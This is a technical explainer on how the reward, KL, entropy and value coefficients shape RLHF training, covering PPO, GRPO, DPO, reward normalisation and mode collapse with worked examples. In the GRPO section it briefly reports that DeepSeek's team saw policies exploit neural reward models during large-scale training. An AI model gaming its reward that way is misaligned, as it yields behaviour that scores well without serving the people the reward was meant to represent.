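# Balancing the reward, reference, entropy and value terms in RLHF

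## The training objective and its coefficients

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Together these probabilities define a distribution over whole responses to a prompt, called the policy in reinforcement learning. RLHF shifts the policy towards responses that earn a high reward. The training objective combines this reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, sometimes a bonus for randomness, and usually an error term for a helper network that predicts reward. Each term has a coefficient, and the coefficients determine what the model learns and often whether training stays stable.

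### Three stages and one objective

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the standard recipe for RLHF. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model, GPT-3, to imitate human demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of the answers that scored well.

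For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, reward-model training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point gap in reward means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a two-point gap means 88%. The loss depends only on these gaps, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The InstructGPT team therefore set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

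The last stage then maximises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the policy's starting point), and β is the KL coefficient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had already used this expression and gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid and that it "plays the role of an entropy bonus".

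### KL divergence and entropy

The average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, and a reference model that picks each half the time. If training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is

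0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model almost never gives. Swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.51 instead, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is and does not involve a reference model. A policy that splits 90/10 between two answers has an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0 for a policy that always gives the same answer.

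When the reference model is even-handed, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus both resist concentration. They come apart when the reference model has a strong preference of its own. Suppose it is the reference model that splits 90/10. A policy that stays there pays no KL penalty, while a move to 50/50 costs 0.51 nats of divergence and doubles the entropy. The entropy bonus favours that move and the KL penalty opposes it. A little algebra makes the relation exact:

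−β × KL = β × entropy of π + β × average of log π₀.

A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight β, plus a term that favours text with high probability under the reference model. The second term matters a great deal for language, because most tokens in the vocabulary are wrong at most positions.

In the two-response case with an even reference model, if A scores 1 and B scores 0, moving to 90/10 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and adds a penalty of 0.37β. The move therefore improves the objective whenever β is below about 1.09. β is measured in reward points per nat, and it sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each nat of divergence from the reference model. The best split for each value of β has a closed-form solution.

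### The full loss

Classic RLHF runs the last stage with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combined its terms into one expression. With the signs turned round so that lower is better, the loss for one token is

L = −min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) + c₁ (V − R)² − αH.

A is the advantage, which measures how much better the token turned out than a baseline expectation. V is the value network's (or critic's) prediction of the reward still to come, R is the target for that prediction, and c₁ is the value coefficient. H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and α is the entropy coefficient, which Schulman and colleagues write as c₂. ρ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and ε, often 0.2, sets how far that ratio can move before the loss stops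 encouraging further movement.

β does not appear because PPO for language models normally charges the KL penalty inside the reward, before computing any advantage. Other algorithms put β × KL beside the other terms in the loss.

The PPO paper also has a β, which is regularly confused with the one in RLHF. PPO's β penalises distance from the policy of the previous update, as an alternative to clipping for limiting step size. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL-penalty variant averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39. Clipping became the standard method. The β in RLHF penalises distance from a model that stays fixed, usually for the whole run, so it affects where the policy can end up as well as how fast it moves.

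Many RLHF implementations omit the entropy bonus. In *Lecture 4* of his online RLHF course, Lambert writes the combined loss with only a policy term and a value term.

### One response through a PPO step

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and gives the rewards for one real summary. The final token receives the reward model's score, 4.50, and every other token receives only a KL penalty. The table uses that score and the paper's β of 0.05, but shortens the response to four tokens and uses invented probabilities and value predictions.

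| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Reward | Value prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.055 | 3.90 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.035 | 4.60 | −0.07 |
| 4 (end) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 4.40 | 0.10 |

The policy samples a response, and the reward model gives the whole response one score at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues train their reward model only at that position, so its outputs elsewhere are meaningless, and they are almost always negative. The code then looks up each token's probability under the reference model and subtracts a penalty of β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. With β = 0.05, token 1 is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so its penalty is 0.05 × ln 3 = 0.055. Token 3 is half as likely,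 so its penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward. The penalty for a single token can be positive or negative, and only the average over many samples has to be positive.

Next comes the value network, which predicts, before each token, the total reward still to come. Comparing neighbouring predictions gives a surprise for each token:

δ = reward at this token + next prediction − current prediction.

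The surprise at token 1 is −0.055 + 4.20 − 3.90 = 0.245. Nothing follows the last token, so its surprise is 4.50 − 4.40 = 0.10. Generalised advantage estimation then works backwards from the last token, computing each token's advantage as its own surprise plus λ times the advantage of the next token. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95. The response scored 4.50, but the advantages, which the policy learns from, are all 0.56 or less because the value network predicted a high score throughout.

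The update raises the probabilities of tokens 1, 2 and 4 and slightly lowers that of token 3. It also moves each value prediction towards its target, the old prediction plus the advantage, which for token 1 is 4.46. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch of 512 responses before sampling new ones. On the first pass, every ratio ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Once the probability of token 1 passes 0.72 (1.2 times its old value), its policy term is constant and contributes no gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping restricts the incentive to move but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence. Gradients from other tokens can still move a probability past the clipping boundary.

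### GRPO and checkable rewards

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model. For a model with seven billion parameters at 16-bit precision, Lambert puts each at about 14 GB, before counting anything the optimiser stores. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the value network. Besides the memory, they objected that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a network that is accurate at every earlier one. Their replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

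Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Every token in response i receives the same advantage. The loss no longer contains V, R or c₁. It still uses clipping, and β × KL moves from the reward into the loss, so the advantage depends only on the rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* still used a trained reward model. Around the same time, other researchers began replacing the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a scheme that keeps the RLHF objective but gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. It used PPO for the optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with GRPO. Its reward for reasoning tasks adds an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. The team avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them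 in large-scale training.

DeepSeek's team sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 are correct and receive a reward of 1, while 12 are wrong and receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no influence and only the KL term, if there is one, has an effect. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds a small constant to it in its statement of GRPO to prevent division by zero.

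GRPO with a checkable reward needs only two of the four models. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many reasoning projects also turn off the KL penalty. Without the penalty, they don't need the reference model either.

### Coefficients that set the goal and coefficients that set the path

Leave the algorithm aside for a moment and write k for the scale of the reward. What training asks of the policy is to maximise

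J(π) = k × average reward − β × KL divergence from π₀ + α × entropy.

Changing k, β or α relative to the others generally changes which policy has the highest J. c₁ is not in the expression at all. The value network writes no text. It supplies a baseline, and subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the policy's update. The proof takes one line. The update weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by its advantage, and a baseline b that does not depend on the chosen token contributes, on average,

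b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

A poor baseline makes the update noisier without making it wrong on average.

That argument is exact when λ = 1. At 0.95, part of each advantage comes from the value network's predictions about later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias the update until the network improves. Real runs also stop well short of the best policy, so settings that change only the path of training, such as c₁, the learning rate, ε, λ and the number of passes per batch, can still change the final model. The distinction is still useful for diagnosis, because c₁ is probably not the first setting to check if a well-trained policy is too far from its reference model.

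### Why only the ratios matter

Doubling k, β and α together doubles J for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. It depends only on the ratios β/k and α/k. A β of 0.05 therefore means little without knowing the spread of the rewards, which is one reason to fix that spread in advance. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their rewards to variance 1 on the reference model's responses.

One might still expect a doubled loss to train the model faster, since the slopes are twice as steep. Under plain stochastic gradient descent it does. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) contrasts this with Adam, the optimiser behind most language-model training, whose steps follow the learning rate whatever the size of the gradients. For each parameter Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by

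learning rate × m / (√v + a tiny constant).

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) shows that multiplying every gradient by c scales both m and √v by c, so the factor cancels in their ratio.

The cancellation holds only if the factor stays the same throughout training and the tiny constant is zero, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) states. Both conditions can matter in practice. Kingma and Ba suggest 10⁻⁸ for the constant, but Huang and colleagues use 10⁻⁵. In a model with a billion parameters and an overall gradient of length 1, a typical entry is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is not much larger than 10⁻⁵. By this rough arithmetic, dividing the whole loss by ten would shrink the updates by about two-thirds with a constant of 10⁻⁵, but by less than 1% with 10⁻⁸. The other condition fails if, for example, the factor changes mid-run and the gradients jump tenfold. At the default settings, m catches up within a few dozen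 steps but v needs a thousand or more, so with otherwise steady gradients the updates grow to about five times their normal size before settling.

Changing the weight of one term, unlike rescaling all of them, can reverse the direction of an update when the policy and value network share parameters. Suppose that, for one shared parameter, the policy term has a gradient of +1 and the value term −2. With c₁ = 0.1 the sum is +0.8, but with c₁ = 1 it is −1, so the parameter moves the other way. Adam cannot undo this because it normalises only the sum. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that engineers often build the policy and value function as two heads on one network body. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) instead describes a value model separate from the policy. c₁ then multiplies every gradient the value network receives, and Adam divides it out. Schulman and colleagues called c₁ "irrelevant"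 in their robotics experiments, where the two networks shared no parameters. Typical values range from 0.1, in Huang and colleagues' settings, to the 0.5–1.0 that Lambert lists, but this tenfold range may make little difference when the networks are separate.

β and α never drop out in this way, because the reward, KL and entropy terms all act on the policy's own parameters. An engineer who doubles the reward in the hope of faster learning will, under Adam, mostly get the effect of halving β and α, unless the code rescales rewards or advantages first.

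## What the coefficients imply for the ideal policy

For any reward, reference model, β and α, the objective J has exactly one best policy, and a short formula gives it. Real runs stop short of that policy, but the formula shows what the chosen coefficients push training toward.

### Deriving the formula

Take k = 1. The KL divergence and the entropy are both averages over the policy's own responses, so for one prompt the objective is

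J(π) = average of [ r − β (log π − log π₀) − α log π ].

Both the KL term and the entropy term contain log π. Collecting them gives

J(π) = −(α + β) × average of [ log π − (β log π₀ + r) / (α + β) ].

Now define a policy

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp( r(x, y)/(α+β) ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in leaves

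J(π) = (α + β) log Z − (α + β) × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique maximiser. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives this derivation with η in place of α. The last line also shows that a policy's J falls below the maximum by (α + β) times its divergence from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity for the case without an entropy bonus.

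The entropy here is that of the distribution over whole responses, and it equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along a response. Code that averages these entropies over tokens instead of summing them uses a different scale for α.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so it rarely produces the best one. With β = 0.5 and no entropy bonus, the three numerators are 0.70, 0.25 × e² = 1.85 and 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73. Dividing each by their sum, 5.28, gives the third row of the table.

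| β | α | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | > 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 0.79 |

The formula divides the reward by α+β and weights the reference model by β/(α+β), so only the relative sizes of the reward, α and β matter. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies every numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

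Z also drops out of any comparison between two responses. Without an entropy bonus,

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this to find the β at which two responses become equally likely, which is the reward gap divided by the log of the ratio between their reference probabilities. The most likely response is A when β is above 1/ln 2.8 = 0.97, C when β is below 1/ln 5 = 0.62, and B in between, so a modest change in β can change which response is most likely under the ideal policy. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch between two high-reward outputs at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

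β and α both dampen the reward, but only β ties the policy to the reference model. The second and last rows of the table have the same total, α + β = 1, so the reward has the same weight in each. Moving half of that total from β to α replaces the reference probabilities with their square roots, which flattens 0.70/0.25/0.05 to roughly 0.54/0.32/0.14 before the reward has any effect. Here the flattening helps, because the reference model had undervalued the best response.

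The entropy bonus can also move most of the ideal policy's probability onto nonsense. If we add a million nonsense responses to the example, each with a reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a billion, they hold 0.1% of the reference model's probability in total. The ideal policy gives them less than 0.1% when β = 1 and α = 0, but 89% when α = β = 0.5, because the square roots of a million small probabilities add up to a large number. Language has far more than a million nonsense strings, which is one reason entropy bonuses cause trouble in practice.

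As α and β both shrink towards zero, the exponential dominates and all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. The divergence from the reference model stays finite. If the reference model answers C one time in twenty, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of ln 20 = 3.00 nats, and the policy at β = 0.1 is already within 0.01 nats of that limit. If several responses tie for the top score and α is zero, they share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference model.

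### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula without the entropy bonus as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the ideal policy is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Setting β = 0.5 squares that probability, as if two independent judges had both passed the text, and β = 0.1 corresponds to ten judges. With a strong penalty, by contrast, the update to the prior is modest (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023).

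For a checkable reward that scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 22,000, enough to take a model from 1% correct to 99.6%. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. With an entropy bonus, the reference model can no longer be read as the Bayesian prior, because the prior is then a flattened version of it.

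Korbak and colleagues conclude that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and exploration is flawless. They argue that the KL term is therefore part of the definition of the desired behaviour, and that it explains why RLHF preserves the fluency and variety of the original model. Their view also distinguishes a badly chosen target from training that never got near the target, two failures that are easy to confuse in a disappointing run. They say that it offers limited guidance for choosing hyperparameters such as β, and that it does not yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

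### How DPO inherits β

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in reverse. If π* follows from a reward, then the reward follows from π*:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z involves a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference. Putting the expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

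−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its β is the same β as in the RLHF objective.

If 80% of people prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the matching reward gap is ln 4 = 1.39. DPO's loss for this pair is lowest when the policy's log-odds of y⁺ over y⁻ differ from the reference model's by 1.39/β. That is a change of 1.39 at β = 1 and 13.9 at β = 0.1. DPO always measures reward in log-odds of human preference, so the meaning of its β doesn't depend on a reward model's scale. A β of 0.1 in PPO matches a β of 0.1 in DPO only if the reward model's scores are still in those units, and normalising the scores removes the match.

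The policy inherits less from the reference model when the preferences look unanimous, as they do when only one person has judged each pair. Fitting a 100% preference requires an infinite reward gap, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference model, and no positive β stops it at a finite distance. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), citing Azar and colleagues, notes that RLHF is partly protected from this because its reward model underfits the data. The reward gap then stays finite, so the KL penalty can still balance it. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) adds that, with limited data, DPO can in theory put very high probability on text that appears nowhere in the training set. The loss constrains the two responses in a pair relative to each other and does little to constrain the probability of other text.

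### How close PPO comes

With α at zero, the ideal policy for each β has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. Plotting reward against divergence for all values of β traces a frontier, and the table contains three points on it: 0.81 at 0.25 nats, 1.38 at 1.11 nats and 2.00 at 2.99 nats. The slope at each point is β, so an extra nat of divergence adds about one point of reward near the β = 1 policy but about a tenth of a point near the β = 0.1 policy.

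Ziegler and colleagues estimated this frontier for a real language model. They used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books by 24 tokens. The reward was a known function, a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. To find the ideal policy's reward at a given β, they drew many continuations from the reference model and averaged their rewards, weighting each by e^(r/β). PPO was still well below the frontier after 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, but much longer training largely closed the gap.

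PPO kept gaining reward at larger divergences, but the team could not feasibly estimate the frontier there. Such estimates are difficult in general because a policy ten nats from the reference model favours text that the reference model produces perhaps once in e¹⁰, or 22,000, attempts, so the estimate needs very many samples for each prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in a similar way, using GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. They ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 and PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and measured reward and divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward at every divergence, even when PPO could train on the true reward and DPO had only preference pairs. They attribute the difference to DPO's more efficient optimisation, since the two methods share an objective. Both comparisons use small models and a sentiment reward,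 so the size of PPO's gap may not carry over to larger systems. But they show that the ideal policy for a run's β can be considerably better than the policy the run produces.

### When the ideal policy gives only one kind of answer

Whether the KL penalty preserves variety, as Korbak and colleagues say it does, depends on the size of β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through a case in which 80% of people prefer one response, 20% prefer another, and the reference model is indifferent. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its share raised to the power 1/β. It reproduces the 80/20 split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the majority's choice appears 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β for RLHF and DPO at 0.01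 to 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues identify two conditions under which even the ideal policy has little variety. One is a small β combined with unequal rewards. At β = 0.001, a value they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely if the reference model gives both the same probability. A reward model almost never gives two good answers exactly the same score, so small and possibly meaningless differences determine which one the policy almost always gives. An entropy bonus alone has the same problem when α is small.

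The other condition is equal rewards combined with a lopsided reference model, and it matters most for checkable answers. When two responses earn the same reward, the second term in the comparison formula is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at the reference model's value for every β. If B and C in the worked example are both correct solutions and A is wrong, the ideal policy produces B five times as often as C. Lowering β pushes A's probability toward zero but doesn't change the ratio of B to C. "Collapse" overstates this result, because the ideal policy would still spread probability evenly over correct answers if the reference model did.

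*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the ideal policy gives every response a probability above zero if the reference model does. But that probability can be 10⁻⁴³, which is so small that no user would ever see the response. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter criterion, that every high-reward response should have a high probability.

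The cause of the loss of variety is also disputed. Training with the usual KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), and textbooks call this direction of the divergence "mode-seeking" because a policy too simple to match a target with two peaks will settle on one of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss to this tendency. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook picture assumes a restricted family of distributions, such as a single bell curve. In their simulations, a flexible distribution fitted both peaks whichever direction they minimised. A language model is very flexible, so their emphasis on the target seems the better starting point.

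The target policy does not explain every training result, though. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. But the formula preserves the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2.

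*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation based on training dynamics. It analyses a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable score for each kind of solution and is trained without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. The expected update raises the score of a correct solution in proportion to how often the policy already samples it. The most common correct solution therefore gains fastest and, in the idealised limit, ends up with all the probability, even though every correct solution earns the same reward. A KL penalty counteracts this drift, but only slightly at β = 0.001.

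Both groups that studied the target also tried to change it. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy and the reference model separate weights in a DPO-style loss, which amounts to adding an entropy term with weight α while keeping β fixed. The new ideal policy is the old one raised to the power β/(α+β) and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling whole responses at a temperature of (α+β)/β. Taking square roots of the β = 0.5 row in the table and rescaling gives the last row exactly. On hard grade-school maths problems, given 128 attempts per problem, their method beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with ordinary token-by-token temperature by 4%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely answer is usually right. The problems came from a sample of 200, so the hard group was small.

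Slocum and colleagues also found that their models never produced mostly nonsense, even at temperatures up to 11, where the formula predicts a large amount of it. This is probably because a DPO-style loss compares only responses in the dataset, so it never pushes the policy all the way to its theoretical optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They pick the correct response that the reference model finds most likely, then raise the reward of every other correct response by β times the log of the ratio of the top response's reference probability to its own. In the example with two correct solutions, C gains β ln 5, which is 0.16 at β = 0.1, and B and C become equally likely. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with this change produced both numbers almost equally often and kept the correct format. The benefit was less clear on open-ended creative questions. With the usual KL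 penalty, the score from a second reward model not used in training rose from 1.28 to 1.45 (standard error about 0.10 for each), but one of the three measures of variety fell slightly.

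## The scale of the reward

The reward always has a weight, k in the objective J, though the configuration file rarely has a coefficient for it. For a learned reward, k is whatever scale the reward model ended up with, so switching to a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely has the effect of halving β.

The spread of scores differs even between reward models trained with the same recipe, although in principle the training loss fixes the units, since a one-point gap should always mean a 73% preference. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons, with four random seeds each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.66 at 1 billion parameters, 1.36 at 2.8 billion and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. With β = 0.05 throughout, the penalty per nat of divergence was 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026 standard deviations of reward, so the largest penalty was 40% higher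 than the smallest. Part of the difference in spread may be legitimate, because a model that is better at telling responses apart should space their scores more widely, and the largest reward model agreed with human choices 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the smallest.

### Normalising the reward model

The earliest fix was to set the scale once, before the policy starts training. Ziegler and colleagues standardised their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 because each retraining of the reward model could otherwise have changed the balance between reward and penalty mid-run. In some runs they retrained it 19 times as the policy improved, each time starting its last layer from random values.

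*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but didn't rescale them, so differences between scores stayed in units of log-odds. A β therefore doesn't transfer between these scores and scores normalised to unit variance without a conversion. Normalising to unit variance also discards the reward model's confidence, which log-odds units preserve. If a reward model has learned little and scores everything about the same, normalising amplifies its noise until its scores are spread as widely as a good model's.

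Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it matters if the code also assigns fixed scores to some outputs. Huang and colleagues give −1 to any summary that lacks an end-of-text token. Their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored one ordinary summary from the fine-tuned model at −3.42 and the human-written summary of the same post at −1.66. On that scale, a summary without the token would score higher than both.

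### Whitening and clipping

Whitening recomputes the scale on every batch. Huang and colleagues include it as an option. Their code subtracts the mean of the rewards, divides by their standard deviation σ, and adds the mean back. In their ablation, runs with reward whitening produced shorter summaries and had a lower win rate, as judged by GPT-3.5. Summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without whitening.

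The summaries may be shorter because the code whitens the per-token rewards, nearly all of which are small KL penalties. Suppose every summary has 50 tokens, a score of 4.5 and a negligible KL penalty. The mean reward per token is then 0.09 and σ is 0.63. Whitening changes the final token's reward from 4.5 to 7.09 and every other token's reward from about zero to −0.053. Each additional token therefore lowers the total reward by about a thirtieth of a point on the original scale, which gives the policy an incentive to stop early. If the average score were negative, the same code would reward extra tokens.

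In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared several of these operations on a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference to training. Normalising rewards and then clipping them to a range of ±δ stabilised training, at least for a while. With δ = 0.3 the run looked stable, but its KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising, which the team took to mean that longer training would reveal a collapse. Wider limits gave higher rewards late in training but did not improve results in human evaluation. The team recommends combining a loose clip with a direct constraint on the policy.

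Clipping the reward is a weak constraint by itself. Clipped rewards differ by at most 2δ, so under the formula for the ideal policy, the ratio of two responses' probabilities can be up to e^(2δ/β) times what it is under the reference model. For δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, that factor is e¹², or about 163,000. However, clipping removes the incentive to chase extreme scores, because all responses above the limit receive the same reward.

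PPO implementations usually whiten the advantages too, this time subtracting the mean. The KL penalty is already part of the advantage at that point, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward and the penalty together and leaves β/k unchanged. The division does change the size of the policy term relative to anything added to the loss separately, such as an entropy bonus. If the advantages shrink during training, whitening enlarges them again, so a fixed entropy coefficient α becomes smaller when measured in reward points. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping advantages could stabilise training much as clipping rewards did, but the limit was harder to choose, so they prefer to adjust the reward instead.

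### What division does to the KL penalty

The effect on β depends on whether the code subtracts the penalty before or after it divides by σ. If it subtracts first, the update for a prompt points along

(1/σ) × [ ∇ average reward − β ∇KL ],

and the trade-off between the two terms is intact. If it divides only the reward, the update is

(1/σ) ∇ average reward − β ∇KL = (1/σ) × [ ∇ average reward − βσ ∇KL ].

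When the reward is divided by σ but the KL penalty is not, the KL coefficient in reward points is βσ. This applies to standard GRPO, which *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives in full, because its penalty is in the loss. It also applies to the final recipe of Zheng and colleagues, which includes the penalty in the reward but adds it after normalising and clipping the score. They compute σ from a running record of all rewards, so β is multiplied by the same factor for every prompt. GRPO computes a separate σ for each prompt, so the factor varies between prompts.

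Moving the penalty inside GRPO's reward would restore the trade-off, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) objects that dividing by σ then gives the penalty a different weight on each prompt, and that σ becomes dependent on β. The first objection assumes that the penalty should have equal weight on every prompt even though the reward does not. Someone who wants the original RLHF objective could equally object to the standard form. The second objection is harder to dismiss. If all the answers to a prompt are correct, their shaped rewards differ only through the penalty, so σ is β times the spread of the log-ratios. Dividing by σ cancels β, so a coefficient of 0.001 pulls the policy back on that prompt as strongly as 0.1, as long as σ is much larger than the small constant added to the denominator.

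### Right-or-wrong rewards

For a reward of 1 or 0 and a pass rate of p, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1−p)). It is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.22 at 5%, so by this formula the penalty is less than half as strong on a prompt with a 5% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. The formula is symmetrical, so the penalty is equally weak on very easy prompts. As the pass rate on a given prompt rises from 5% to 50%, the penalty strengthens, and beyond 50% it weakens again.

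*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) expresses the same effect as a distance. When β is large, the ideal policy for raw rewards is about p(1−p)/(2β²) nats from the starting model, where p is the prompt's pass rate. This distance is only about a fifth as large for a prompt with a 5% pass rate as for one with a 50% pass rate. With standardised rewards, it is about 1/(2β²) for both.

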